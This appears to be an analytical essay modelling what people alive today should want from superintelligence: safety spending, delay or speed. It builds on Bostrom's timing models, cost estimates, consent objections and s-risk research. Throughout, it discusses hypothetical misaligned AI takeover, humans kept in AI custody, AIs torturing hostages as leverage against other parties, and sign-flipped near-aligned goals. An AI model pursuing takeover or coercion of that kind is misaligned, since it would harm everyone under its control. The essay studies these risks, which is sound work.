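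On resources alone, then, L could be close to 0 for anyone whose wants have a limit, which seems to be most people. Someone with unlimited wants, such as a person who would like to run as many happy copies of themselves as the universe can hold, gets only a billionth of the value from a billionth of the universe, so their L is close to 1.

The objection doesn't change the ranking, since aligned AI would still be at least as good as takeover, but it does make the gain from alignment smaller. If L is 0.02, moving one percentage point of probability from takeover to aligned AI is worth about three and a half months of good life to the average person. That is still worth having if it requires no sacrifice, but it would be a poor reason to give up a lot for safety.

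But L stays that low only if a person is very confident that the AI would be generous. Suppose they are 90% sure of custody with an L of 0.02, and think there is a 10% chance that everyone survives but gets no new medicine. Their L is then 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.97, or about 0.12, and more than four fifths of it comes from the outcome they think unlikely. For L to stay low, people given 12 stars each would also need to be free to use them as they liked. Yudkowsky and Soares's examples of distorted preferences are a reason to doubt that an AI would allow that, even if it gave away a great many resources.

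Even if a misaligned AI would treat people generously, the reply shows that safety work is worth doing when it requires little sacrifice. But it justifies making safety a high priority only if there is a real chance that the AI would be less generous.

### Extra wealth and extra years might add less and less

The L of 0.97 for bare survival counts every year equally. Many people would value later years differently from earlier ones, and the figure is sensitive to how they value them.

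Bostrom models the diminishing value of extra years with a standard formula in which the value of a life rises with its length raised to the power 0.74, so doubling a lifespan makes a life about 1.7 times as valuable. The exponent comes from studies of how people value years of life. The table uses this formula, the 3% discount rate and a doubled quality of life under aligned AI. The takeover it covers is one in which nobody dies, nobody gets new medicine and life otherwise stays as it is.

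| How people value future years | L for bare survival |
|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 0.97 |
| Diminishing value | 0.93 |
| 3% annual discount | 0.44 |
| Diminishing value and 3% discount | 0.35 |
| Diminishing value, 3% discount, and life twice as good under aligned AI | 0.61 |

Diminishing value on its own makes little difference, because 1,400 years is so much longer than 40. Discounting has most of the effect, because at 3% a year anything after the first century or two matters little. The last row combines the middle settings from Bostrom's more elaborate models. On those settings, people who survive a takeover without new medicine lose about three fifths of the value they would have had under aligned AI.

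A more extreme view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, could bring the loss close to zero. It holds that dying before about seventy is a misfortune but living much longer adds little, so an ordinary lifespan would give most people nearly everything that matters. L for bare survival would then be near 0 if life under aligned AI were no better per year, and about 0.5 if it were twice as good.

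Bostrom rejects the full cup view. He suspects that it appeals to people because old age now brings illness, loneliness and a loss of independence, which rejuvenation medicine would largely remove. He also cites a study in which researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up to spend the rest in excellent health. More than two thirds would give up a month at most. The result shows that very old and sick people often value more time highly. It's weaker evidence about the value of a ninth century of life, since nobody has lived long enough to judge that.

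Another of Bostrom's readers pointed out that many people, religious and otherwise, find biological immortality repellent. An aligned AI would let them refuse it. How much they would lose in a misaligned AI's custody would depend little on medicine and largely on whether the AI left their families, communities and customs alone. They might lose very little if it did, but a great deal if it moved them into shelters.

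Extra wealth probably loses its value faster than extra years of life. Bostrom cites the economists Robert Hall and Chad Jones, who argued in 2007 that as societies get richer, extra consumption becomes less valuable while extra years of life stay valuable. If they are right, a misaligned AI could keep nearly all the resources without harming people alive today much, but withholding medicine would still harm them badly.

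The reply therefore still holds under diminishing value, but in a weaker form. Aligned AI is still better for the living, but people who discount the future heavily, or who want only an ordinary lifespan, lose less in custody. Their loss is still large unless they hold something close to the full cup view and also expect ordinary life to continue undisturbed.

### "Aligned" might mean aligned to a few people

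The dominance reply assumes that an aligned AI would serve people alive today. A superintelligence could instead do exactly what a dictator or a company's owners wanted. Most people would then depend on those rulers much as they would on a misaligned AI after a takeover, and the rulers might not treat them any better.

*Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* warns that people differ enormously in how moral they are, and that the sort of person who would seize power for a small group is likely to be among the worst. But it also points out that cruel leaders often harm people to gain or keep power. A ruler with secure power and abundant technology would have less need to do so. That should reduce the danger somewhat, though it offers no protection from a ruler who enjoys cruelty.

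To include this in the model, let a be the probability that an aligned AI serves only a few people, and let f be the share of the full value that everyone else would then get. L keeps its meaning as the loss compared with an AI that serves the living in general. Moving probability from takeover to aligned AI then helps the average person only if

L > a × (1 − f).

Suppose half of aligned AIs would serve only a few people and give everyone else half the full value. The average person's expected loss under aligned AI is then 0.25 of the full value. If a takeover would leave survivors without new medicine, the expected loss from takeover, L, is at least 0.97, and alignment is still far better. If a takeover would kill 5% of people and give the rest 90% of the value, L is 0.145, and more alignment of this kind would make the average person worse off.

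So the objection is strongest for someone who expects a generous misaligned AI and stingy human rulers. Those expectations fit together poorly, because the main reason to expect generosity from a misaligned AI is that it would need so little of its resources to be generous, and the same would be true of human rulers with a superintelligence. In an exchange under Bostrom's paper, one reader warned that the powerful might align AI to themselves and dominate everyone else forever. Another replied that rulers who were mostly selfish, but not sadistic, would probably still help the poor if it took almost none of their resources. Most humans already care a little about other humans, while nobody knows whether a misaligned AI would. Someone could still expect worse from human rulers if they thought power would go to a person who wanted others to be beneath them, since being generous would work against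 that goal.

Only a narrower version of the reply holds. People alive today always gain when a takeover becomes less likely and an AI that serves them becomes correspondingly more likely, but technical work on alignment provides only part of that shift. The rest depends on who controls the AI, so preventing a small group from seizing it can benefit people alive today as much as preventing the AI itself from seizing power.

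## What the living should want: safety work, delay or speed

Safety work and delay can both make a takeover less likely, but safety work requires money and skilled people's time, while delay leads to deaths.

If safety work takes no extra time, people alive today gain from it whenever L is above zero and the work uses a reasonable amount of resources. But delay helps them only if it reduces risk enough to outweigh the deaths in the meantime, which depends on L, how quickly safety improves and how quickly people are dying.

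### A fair price for safety work

Economists price small risks of death with the "value of a statistical life", the amount a large group would pay in total for cuts in risk that save one life on average. American agencies use about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per person.

Chad Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, builds a model on this calculation and gives no weight to future generations. His baseline is a one-time 1% risk, in ten years, that AI kills everyone. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He finds it best to spend 15.8% of GDP in each of the ten years. Across 10 million random draws of the uncertain inputs, the best amount averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% in 65% of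 the draws and zero in 33%.

These results look too high for their inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to about 1.6 years' GDP. That spending lowers the risk of death from 1% to 0.67%, and Jones values a remaining life at about 120 years of consumption, so the benefit is about 0.4 of a year's GDP. The March 2025 version of the paper appears to mix one-year and ten-year units. With consistent units, the baseline inputs justify no spending. Some spending is worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%, and at 5% the best amount is roughly 8% of GDP a year. A 5% risk is not outlandish. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

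Each person's risk of death falls in proportion to the death toll of a takeover. If a takeover would kill half of humanity, a 10% chance of takeover is a 5% risk of death, and heavy spending is still worthwhile. If it would kill 5% of humanity, the risk of death is 0.5%, and on these inputs heavy spending isn't worthwhile. In the paper's results, halving the baseline risk cuts the optimal level of spending to 8.3% of GDP. But the inputs are pessimistic about how much risk spending can remove. They imply that the first 1% of a year's GDP, nearly $300 billion in the United States, would remove less than 1% of the removable risk.

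A much smaller programme is easier to justify. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley estimate that a list of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion over a decade, with at most $10 billion of that for AI safety and governance. They assume the measures would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the official range, and discount the total at 7% a year for ten years. This gives a benefit of $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive.

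The figure of 0.1 percentage points is a judgment, which Shulman and Thornley defend by imagining a huge number of worlds like ours and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Their best guess is five times higher. The AI measures would be worth their cost with a far smaller effect. On their figures, living Americans would recoup $10 billion of spending on AI safety if it lowered the chance of such a catastrophe by about 0.002 percentage points, or 1 in 50,000.

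Their definition of a catastrophe requires the death of more than half of humanity, so it leaves out many survivable takeovers. For a takeover that killed one person in twenty, the break-even would rise to about 0.02 percentage points, or roughly 1 in 5,000. Only someone who thought safety research almost useless would reject it at that threshold.

Both studies also value only the few decades left in an ordinary life, so a takeover that killed nobody would count as no loss. But the case for speed depends on aligned AI giving people centuries more life. Anyone who accepts that premise should value safety work by L and not by deaths alone, which makes the work worth much more.

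### Bostrom's timing model

Besides launching now or never, people could launch later, when the risk is lower. Bostrom's second model covers that option.

In the model, everyone has the same constant yearly death rate before launch, m0, set at 1/40, or 2.5%. After a successful launch, the rate falls to m1, set at 1/1,400. Launching today carries a risk p0 of catastrophe. Safety work cuts the remaining risk by a fixed proportion each year, so launching after t years carries a risk of p0 × e^(−rt). If the yearly cut is 10%, r is about 0.105, and a 50% risk falls to 45% after one year and 40.5% after two.

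Bostrom treats the catastrophe as the death of everyone. To cover takeovers that people survive, one can multiply the risk by L, as in the go/no-go model. Launching after t years then gives the average living person an expected

(1 − e^(−m0 t))/m0 + e^(−m0 t) × (1 − L p0 e^(−rt))/m1

years of good life. The first part is the time they live while waiting. The second is the chance that they are still alive at launch, multiplied by what the launch is then worth. Setting the rate of change to zero gives

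best delay = (1/r) × ln[L p0 (m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)],

or no delay if the result is negative. With L at 1, the formula reproduces Bostrom's own table of best delays, except for one misprint that a reader of the paper found.

Suppose p0 is 50% and safety improves by 10% a year. The best delay is 9.4 years if L is 1, 9.1 years if L is 0.97 and 2.8 years if L is 0.5. If L is 0.25, no delay is worthwhile.

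For example, waiting one year cuts the risk by five percentage points, but 2.5% of people die in that time. If L is 1, the wait adds about 52 years to the average person's expected life, because a takeover would deprive people of everything aligned AI could give them. If L is 0.25, the same cut in risk is worth only a quarter as much, and the people who die lose more because the launch they missed would have given them a longer expected life. The wait then shortens the average person's expected life by about 12 years.

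So someone with an L of 0.97 should prefer launching today to never launching, even if a takeover is certain. But if the risk of takeover is 50%, they should prefer waiting nine years to launching today. Even if superintelligence is worth its risks compared with never having it, it doesn't follow that people should hurry.

L and p0 affect the best length of delay only through their product. A 50% chance of a takeover with an L of 0.5 justifies the same delay as a 25% chance of universal death. With 10% yearly progress, some delay is worthwhile if the product is above about 19%. Waiting should stop once the product falls to that level, so the risk at launch is still large under this model.

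The timing result hardly depends on the 1,400-year figure, which Bostrom told a reader he had picked "somewhat arbitrarily" as an illustration. If aligned AI let people live for ever, the 19% threshold would barely move. If a takeover would leave everyone with an ordinary lifespan and no new medicine, m1 drops out of the formula, and the best delay is 9.1 years however long aligned AI would let people live. This is because longer lives under aligned AI increase the loss from a takeover and the loss from dying before the launch by the same proportion.

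The rate of safety progress, r, matters much more. The best delay is longest when progress is moderate, because waiting achieves little if progress is very slow and doesn't need to last long if it is very fast. In this model, Barnett's belief that delay would barely reduce the danger amounts to believing that r is close to zero. If he is right, the living should want speed at almost any L.

Better safety work raises r, so it can bring the launch closer. If L is 1 and the starting risk is 50%, raising yearly progress from 10% to 50% shortens the best delay from 9.4 years to 3.9 and lowers the risk at launch from 19% to about 3%. The average person gains more than 300 expected years. People who want advanced AI soon therefore have a strong reason to fund safety work, unless they think L is very low.

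### The model's death rate is too high

Bostrom uses a death rate of 2.5% a year because a constant rate has to be that high to leave people an average of 40 more years. At that rate, 205 million people would die each year, whereas the actual number is 62 million, or 0.76% of the population. Real death rates are low for most people and climb steeply in old age.

This matters because whether to wait one more year depends on how many people will die in that year, not on how many will die decades later. The table uses the same 50% risk and 10% progress with both death rates.

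| L | Best delay at a 2.5% death rate | Best delay at a 0.76% death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.4 years | 20.0 years |
| 0.97 | 9.1 years | 19.7 years |
| 0.5 | 2.8 years | 13.4 years |
| 0.25 | None | 6.8 years |
| 0.1 | None | None |

At the actual death rate, some delay is worthwhile once L × p0 is above about 6%, rather than 19%. If the chance of takeover is 50%, some delay is worthwhile for any L above about 0.12.

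The longest delays in the right-hand column are somewhat too long, because the death rate of people alive now will rise as they age. If it rose to 1% over twenty years, the best delay for an L of 1 would be about 17 years. The 6% threshold doesn't need this correction, because it concerns only whether to start waiting.

Even with the lower death rate, the model doesn't always favour delay. Someone who puts the chance of takeover at 10% and L at 0.5 gets a product of 5%, just under the threshold. And if safety improved by only 1% a year, the threshold would be 39%. The correction makes delay look much better than in Bostrom's tables, but only for people who think waiting would reduce the risk quite fast.

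### When to pause

A year of delay may reduce the risk much more at some times than at others. Before advanced AI exists, safety researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Once it exists, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it in their research. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at that point, followed by diminishing returns as researchers finish the easier problems.

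His multiphase model quantifies this idea. In one scenario, the system is ready but nobody has deployed it. The risk then falls by 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year from then on. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. If it starts at 5%, the best pause is 3.6 months, and if it starts at 1%, launching at once is best.

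Putting L into a plain life-years version of this scenario, with a 50% risk of takeover at the start, gives the following pauses.

| L | Best pause at a 2.5% death rate | Best pause at a 0.76% death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 0.5 | 1.3 years | 3.5 years |
| 0.25 | 8 months | 1.3 years |
| 0.1 | 3.6 months | 1.3 years |

A short pause is worthwhile here even for someone who thinks they would lose only a tenth of what aligned AI offers if there were a takeover. In the first 3.6 months, the risk falls from 50% to about 35%, while about 0.2% of people die at the actual death rate. Under steady 10% progress, the same person should want no delay at all. A low L is therefore a much better argument against waiting a long time before advanced AI exists than against testing it for a few months once it does.

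Bostrom also lets people change how soon the system arrives. Suppose it would normally arrive in five years, with the risk falling by 5% a year until then. If the risk is 50% today, the best plan in his model is to get the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, which means launching 3.7 years before the system would otherwise have been ready. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should move quickly towards the capability and be ready to slow down before deploying it fully.

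Going fast is good advice only if the pause follows. Suppose developers would deploy the system as soon as they had it, so that the risk fell by 5% a year and there was no windfall. With a 50% risk and an L of 1, the best wait would then be 8.8 years, even at Bostrom's high death rate. At the actual rate, someone with an L of 0.5 should want to wait nearly 15 years. People who help speed up AI are therefore betting that somebody will pause at the right moment.

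It is doubtful that anybody will pause. Bostrom finds one kind of pause relatively attractive, where the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions. This needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he also writes that present leads are a few months, which is shorter than most of the pauses in the table. A longer pause would need competitors or governments to cooperate.

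He lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early and discredit later ones, or drive the work into secret or military programmes. Computing power and algorithms might keep improving, so that progress is explosive when the pause ends. The pause might also become permanent. One reader replied that much of the list describes pauses that fail, and that a successful one would also stop progress on algorithms and chips. That is partly fair, but people choosing a policy can't be sure of getting a successful pause. The danger of a permanent halt is especially serious for people alive today, since it would leave them with the 40 years they already have.

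Setting a launch date in advance may be a mistake. In another version of the model, nobody knows how risky the system is, and researchers run a new test each time they have cut the risk by another fifth. The best policy is to launch sooner after good results and later after bad ones. In the scenario described above, testing raises the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. With faster progress in the later years, testing shortens the average wait by about two years while the risk at launch rises slightly. Testing raises expected value in every scenario Bostrom tries, though usually by less than 4%. He adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge will act on the results.

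### If later years count for less

The formula counts every future year equally. Bostrom also tries a 3% yearly discount, a life twice as good under aligned AI, and diminishing value for extra years. The table shows the delays he finds best when yearly progress is 10% and a catastrophe kills everyone (L = 1).

| How people value the future | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk | 80% starting risk |
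|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| 3% discount, life twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| 3% discount, life twice as good, diminishing value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the delay in the second row because the extra centuries lose most of their value, while dying soon remains nearly as bad as before. A better life under aligned AI counteracts this, because impatient people want it to start soon. If the improvement is large enough, a higher discount rate makes the best launch date earlier. People become more cautious if each added year is worth less than the one before, because they then care more about keeping the years they already expect than about adding to a very long life.

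These results leave out another effect that discounting has when a takeover is survivable. It lowers L, from 0.97 to 0.44 if everyone keeps an ordinary lifespan but gets no new medicine. People then have less to lose in the takeover, so the best delay at a 50% risk falls from 9.1 years to 3.6 instead of rising.

When the risk starts at 50%, the best choice under each of these changes is still to wait, but not for very long. The changes matter more at a 20% risk, where the best choice ranges from launching at once to waiting two and a half years. The choice of death rate makes a bigger difference than any of them.

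### Longer lives without superintelligence

If medicine could slow ageing without superintelligence, people could be far more cautious about developing superintelligence. Bostrom gives the example of people who become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. They might sensibly delay superintelligence for fifty years, because they would be less likely to die in that time than people today are in ten years.

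He also models a sudden fall in the death rate to 1/1,400 a year when the system becomes available. With a 50% starting risk, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 at a 3% discount rate, and to 14.9 at a lower rate. The pause still ends, because people who have stopped ageing may still want the better life that aligned AI could bring.

Several readers thought the paper gave these alternatives too little weight. One complained that it treats life extension without superintelligence as a side case and never estimates its likelihood. The criticism is reasonable, since a good chance of effective anti-ageing drugs within twenty years would weaken the case for hurrying now. Bostrom answers that progress has been slow and that new treatments need long trials before they reach most people. Barnett's doubts about narrow medical AI support this answer. But weaker AI systems may speed up ordinary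 medical research, and Bostrom counts that as another reason for any pause to come late.

Other readers suggested cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. If it worked, people who died before the launch could still benefit from it. Bostrom agrees that progress in cryonics would lengthen the best delay, and he thinks there is a decent chance that existing methods are good enough. But hardly anyone signs up, so cryonics does almost nothing to reduce what the world's population loses by waiting.

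### The old and the young

A frail old woman and her healthy grandson could agree on every fact about AI and still want launch dates decades apart, a conflict of interest that is lost in an average death rate. The formula also works for one person if their own chance of dying replaces m0. With 10% yearly progress, someone with a 10% chance of dying in the coming year gains from a delay only if L × p0 is above about 48%. For someone with a 0.2% chance, the threshold is about 1%.

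Bostrom draws the same contrast, and adds that people who are poor or miserable have less to lose from an early launch and more to gain. He argues that the best launch date moves earlier if policy gives extra weight to the worst off. He also finds that people in poor countries have less time to wait, since they can expect fewer remaining years on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

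How much weight the old should get depends on what makes somebody badly off. A person of 80 may have few years left but has already had many good ones. Bostrom thinks those past years don't weaken a person's claim to more life. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless one of them gets the only dose of a drug, and he thinks the younger child's claim is no stronger. His argument is persuasive for two people who would die at the same age, but less so for a choice between someone of 85 and someone of 20, because a failed launch could deprive the younger person of an ordinary adulthood that the older one has already had.

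Most deaths occur among the old, so most people's own death rate is well below the 0.76% average. If everyone voted in their own interest, the majority would want a longer delay than the average suggests. If aligned AI would cure ageing, the average is still the right figure for adding up expected years of life, so the policy that gives people the most years in total may not be the one most of them would choose.

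### Whether people have agreed to the gamble

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom writes nothing about consent. Häggström thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He doesn't demand unanimous consent, which he admits would amount to a ban.

Häggström also doubts that the models capture what people want. If someone asked an ordinary person what risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, he expects they would find the question absurd and would not name even 1%. A defender of the models could answer that such people misunderstand their own interests. Häggström calls that a kind of paternalism, and he rejects it when it means accepting a high chance that everyone dies. He also cares about future generations, whom the models leave out. When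 one reader reran the timing model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations, an eight-month wait grew to 11 years.

The objection about consent holds even if the gamble is a good one. Surgeons need a patient's permission even for operations that would very probably help, and a patient can refuse surgery without stopping anyone else from having it, whereas nobody could opt out of a launch. A low L does not remove the problem, because people might do quite well in an AI's custody and still have the right to refuse the risk of ending up there. But delay raises the same problem, because the people who would die during a ten-year pause have not agreed to it, and a majority vote by the young would not amount to their agreement.

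In reply to a reader who raised a similar worry, Bostrom pointed out that an analysis of the risks of surgery can help a patient, who makes the final decision. An analysis of the risks of AI can likewise be useful, whoever ought to decide about AI. He expects the actual decision process to be neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so he is more interested in which way people with some influence should push.

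That is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't justify acting on the result without asking anyone. Häggström suspects the paper's restriction to existing people works as a "deniability clause", which would let Bostrom disown reckless policies that others draw from the paper. Bostrom conceded to the same reader that people may well quote it in that loose way. Anyone who quotes it that way to argue for speed leaves out the pause before deployment, which is best at most levels of risk in his multiphase scenarios.

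## The chance of being treated worse than death

An AI that keeps people alive can also make them suffer, so surviving a takeover could be worse than dying. A cure for ageing would make this danger worse, because death now limits how long a person can suffer, and an AI that could stop ageing could keep its victims alive for centuries.

The values of L given so far for different kinds of custody apply only if survivors would have lives worth living. If some takeovers left people worse off than dead, the average loss could be much larger, even for someone who expects survivors of a typical takeover to be treated generously.

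Most research on such outcomes concerns "s-risks", short for suffering risks. Tobias Baumann's *S-risk FAQ* (2017) gives the usual definition: risks of events that would cause suffering on a cosmic scale, relative to the suffering already expected in the future. This definition is a poor fit for the interests of people alive today. An AI that filled galaxies with suffering digital minds would be an s-risk even if it left everyone now alive in comfort, while one that tormented all eight billion of them might not qualify, because the future could hold vastly more minds than that. The research is still useful here because it examines closely why a powerful AI would hurt anyone.

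### Why an AI would hurt people it keeps alive

An AI that is indifferent to people has no reason to torment them, and s-risk researchers accept this. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* says that an AI would be indifferent to suffering under most possible goals, so most alignment failures would not produce one that wanted more of it.

But anyone who expects people to survive a takeover can't rely much on this reply. On Greenblatt's account, people survive only if the AI has some motive to spare them, so indifference can't be what protects them. An AI with motives that involve people could also want to do unpleasant things to them, though that doesn't make torment likely, since most reasons for keeping something alive aren't hostile.

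Training might leave an AI with distorted preferences about people. Greenblatt gives the example of an AI that rewires everyone's brain to approve of it. One reader of the notes thought that if an AI seized power with a trace of concern for humans, that concern would be badly distorted 99% of the time, though the reader admitted making up the number. The reader imagined crude simulated humans praising the AI's work around the clock.

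Whether such an alteration is worse than death depends on what the person is like afterwards. If the AI turned a woman into a contented but different person, she would lose about as much as if she had died, so L would be about 1. If it left her recognisably herself but in constant distress, L would be above 1.

Training could also make AIs spiteful. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that training might favour AIs that harm others, much as evolution gave some humans malevolent traits, or that AIs might copy vengefulness from human writing. It cites hostile messages that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sent in 2023, but these are weak evidence, because a chatbot can imitate an angry person without any lasting wish to hurt someone.

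Finally, an AI could hurt people to put pressure on somebody else. If another AI or an alien civilisation cared what happened to humans, a hostile AI could threaten to torture people unless the other party gave something up, and it might carry out the threat to make later ones believable. Greenblatt thinks this would probably lead to outcomes worse than death, but doubts that anyone would care enough about a powerless group of humans to bother. But trade with aliens who care about humans is also one of his reasons for expecting people to survive, and the more such aliens would give up to keep people alive, the more useful people would be as hostages.

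AIs would have good reason to avoid carrying out threats, since doing so leaves both sides worse off. But the Center on Long-Term Risk notes that rational humans have the same reason to avoid wars and sometimes fight them anyway.

### Cruel rulers with an aligned AI

The danger could also come from an AI that does exactly what its owners want. The reader of Bostrom's paper who warned of permanent domination by the powerful called it a "neglected fourth possibility", alongside ordinary life, very long life and death, and pictured large numbers of people in inescapable servitude. Someone had suggested to this reader that kind rulers would set up reserves where the powerless could live happily. The reader accepted that people are somewhat altruistic, but asked why most people would end up in those reserves rather than under a crueller ruler.

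Others pointed out that past tyrants such as slave owners profited from their slaves, while a ruler whose machines do everything better has no economic use for servants. The first reader replied that rulers also want to feel dominant, and mentioned kings who made their subjects call them "Your Majesty". This motive is plausible, and machines might not satisfy it, but it explains humiliation better than it explains torture. Another reader pictured an emperor who gives everyone eternal luxury and brainwashes them into gratitude, and thought this would arguably be much better than today's world.

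A more pessimistic reader asked how veganism was doing, implying that humans have not been kind to the animals in their power. Humans get food from animals, whereas these rulers would need nothing from their subjects. Still, the comparison shows that those with absolute power can cause enormous suffering without hating their victims.

The Center on Long-Term Risk adds two reasons to worry about who would rule. Sadism tends to occur with narcissism, psychopathy and a talent for manipulation, so people who enjoy cruelty may be unusually likely to seek power and good at getting it. And many people who aren't sadists believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. A ruler with that belief could punish opponents for centuries while treating everybody else well. This seems more likely than a ruler who torments the whole world, because it requires only a common human attitude and great power.

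### How likely the authors think this is

None of these authors gives a probability that people alive today would be treated worse than death after a takeover. The nearest figure is Greenblatt's 8% chance that an AI's active wish to kill or alter people would cause many deaths. He counts some drastic alterations as deaths, so part of the 8% may be outcomes worse than death. He also says other outcomes as bad as death or worse are possible, but gives no probability for them. The chance of being treated worse than death could therefore be above or below 8%.

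Researchers disagree about how likely s-risks are. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, guesses in its overview *‘S-risks’* that outcomes worse than extinction are very unlikely, and much less likely than extinction. The Center on Long-Term Risk says much the same about the worst s-risks, although reducing s-risks is its main purpose. Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that s-risks are about as likely as extinction. Rozas (2023), in *Review of the book*, summarises a book in which Baumann argues only that the likelihood of s-risks is not negligible and that people can affect it.

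Part of the disagreement is about how bad an outcome has to be to count. None of these estimates applies directly to people alive today. Their risk could be lower, because many s-risks involve only digital minds or animals on other planets, or higher, because a catastrophe for eight billion people doesn't have to be cosmic in scale. For example, 80,000 Hours describes a permanent totalitarian dictatorship as an outcome worse than extinction, and that could happen on one planet. It also thinks fewer than 50 people in the world work explicitly on s-risks, so few people have checked these guesses.

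### How a small chance changes the loss fraction

Let q be the share of takeovers that leave people worse off than dead, and suppose those takeovers are k times as bad for people as aligned AI would be good. Let L₀ be the loss fraction in all other takeovers. Then

L = (1 − q) × L₀ + q × (1 + k).

The last term is 1 + k because the victims lose everything aligned AI would have given them and suffer the harm as well.

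Someone might have a very hopeful view of the typical takeover, in which nobody dies and custody has 90% of the value of aligned AI, so L₀ is 0.10. If 1% of takeovers are instead ten times as bad as aligned AI is good, the average takeover is worth 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.01 × 10, or about 0.79, so L is 0.21. The table gives L for other values.

| Share of takeovers worse than death | As bad as aligned AI is good | Ten times as bad | A hundred times as bad |
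|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 1% | 0.12 | 0.21 | 1.11 |
| 10% | 0.29 | 1.19 | 10.19 |

The last figure in the 1% row means that the average takeover is worse than everyone dying immediately, even though 99 takeovers in 100 leave people nearly as well off as aligned AI would. Launching superintelligence is then better than never launching it only if the chance of takeover is below about 88%. Without the 1% chance of being treated worse than death, launching is better however likely a takeover is.

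The same formula covers cruelty towards a minority. L is the same for the average person if an AI has a 1% chance of tormenting everyone or if it is certain to torment 1% of people, provided nobody knows in advance who the victims will be.

The risk of being treated worse than death also applies under human rulers. If 1% of aligned AIs served someone who made life ten times as bad as aligned AI could make it good, the average person's expected loss under aligned AI would be 0.11, slightly more than the 0.10 that the hopeful person expects to lose in a takeover without cruelty. If 1% of takeovers are equally terrible, the hopeful person's expected loss in a takeover, L, rises to 0.21 and alignment is better again. The comparison depends on whether a cruel AI or a cruel ruler is more likely, and the evidence doesn't settle that.

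### Whether these multiples mean anything

A choice between death and a gamble can give meaning to the phrase "ten times as bad as aligned AI is good." Suppose a man could either die now or take a gamble that would probably give him life under aligned AI but might give him the torment. If he would accept the gamble when the chance of torment is below 1 in 11 and refuse it when the chance is higher, then for him the torment is ten times as bad as aligned AI is good. If his cutoff is 1 in 101, it is a hundred times as bad. Plenty of people would refuse even a 1 in 101 chance of centuries of torture, so the larger multiple isn't absurd.

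The cure for ageing makes such large multiples plausible. For 1,400 years of torment to be ten times as bad as aligned AI is good, each year must be ten times as bad as a good year is good. If the torment lasted only 40 years, each year would have to be 350 times as bad. For someone who discounts future years at 3%, length alone adds little, because even endless torment counts for only about 33 years. They can still reach a multiple of ten, but only if they think a year of torment is ten times as bad as a good year is good.

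Some people would refuse the gamble at any odds. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes moral views on which avoiding the worst suffering takes priority over everything else, which would make the multiple infinite. Few people live as if they held such a view, since most accept a small risk of terrible injury whenever they travel by car. Someone who did hold it wouldn't necessarily favour stopping AI, because a world without superintelligence also contains torture. They would have to compare the chances of extreme suffering in each future.

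It is harder to say whether tiny guessed probabilities should decide policy. Sander Beckers, in *AAAI*, describes the idea that AI causing extreme human suffering deserves serious consideration however unlikely it is, and he considers the philosophy behind that idea problematic. The table shows one practical problem. At a multiple of 100, L is 0.11 if the share of terrible takeovers is 0.01% and 1.11 if it is 1%, and nobody has evidence that could tell those two shares apart.

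Extremely good possibilities matter too. Suppose torment is ten times as bad as aligned AI is good, using the value Bostrom's model gives to aligned AI. If aligned AI were worth ten times that value, the same torment would be only as bad as aligned AI is good, and a 1% share of it would give an L of 0.12 instead of 0.21.

These are good reasons not to let the largest multiples settle whether to build superintelligence at all, but the danger should still count. A one-in-a-hundred chance isn't tiny, and people routinely insure against less likely disasters. A sensible compromise is to give the worst outcomes most weight when choosing precautions that require little money or delay, since these are worthwhile even if the guesses are several times too high.

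Bostrom leaves fates worse than death out of his models. He sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, and one reader assumed that these included such fates. Another replied that they "occur every day", and that the medical powers described in the paper would make far worse ones possible. The second reader is mostly right. Bostrom's examples of arcane topics include aliens, simulations and trade between superintelligences, so threats against alien civilisations are outside his scope. But cruel rulers are a familiar danger, and medicine that can restore any body could also keep a prisoner alive to suffer longer.

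### When alignment almost works

An AI that is nearly aligned might be more likely to treat people worse than death than one whose goals have nothing to do with people. On the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik illustrates this with an AI that has a perfect description of human values and instructions to maximise them. If an error flips a plus sign to a minus, the AI does everything it can to produce what humans most hate. An AI built to maximise paperclips would not do that, even if the same error made it minimise them.

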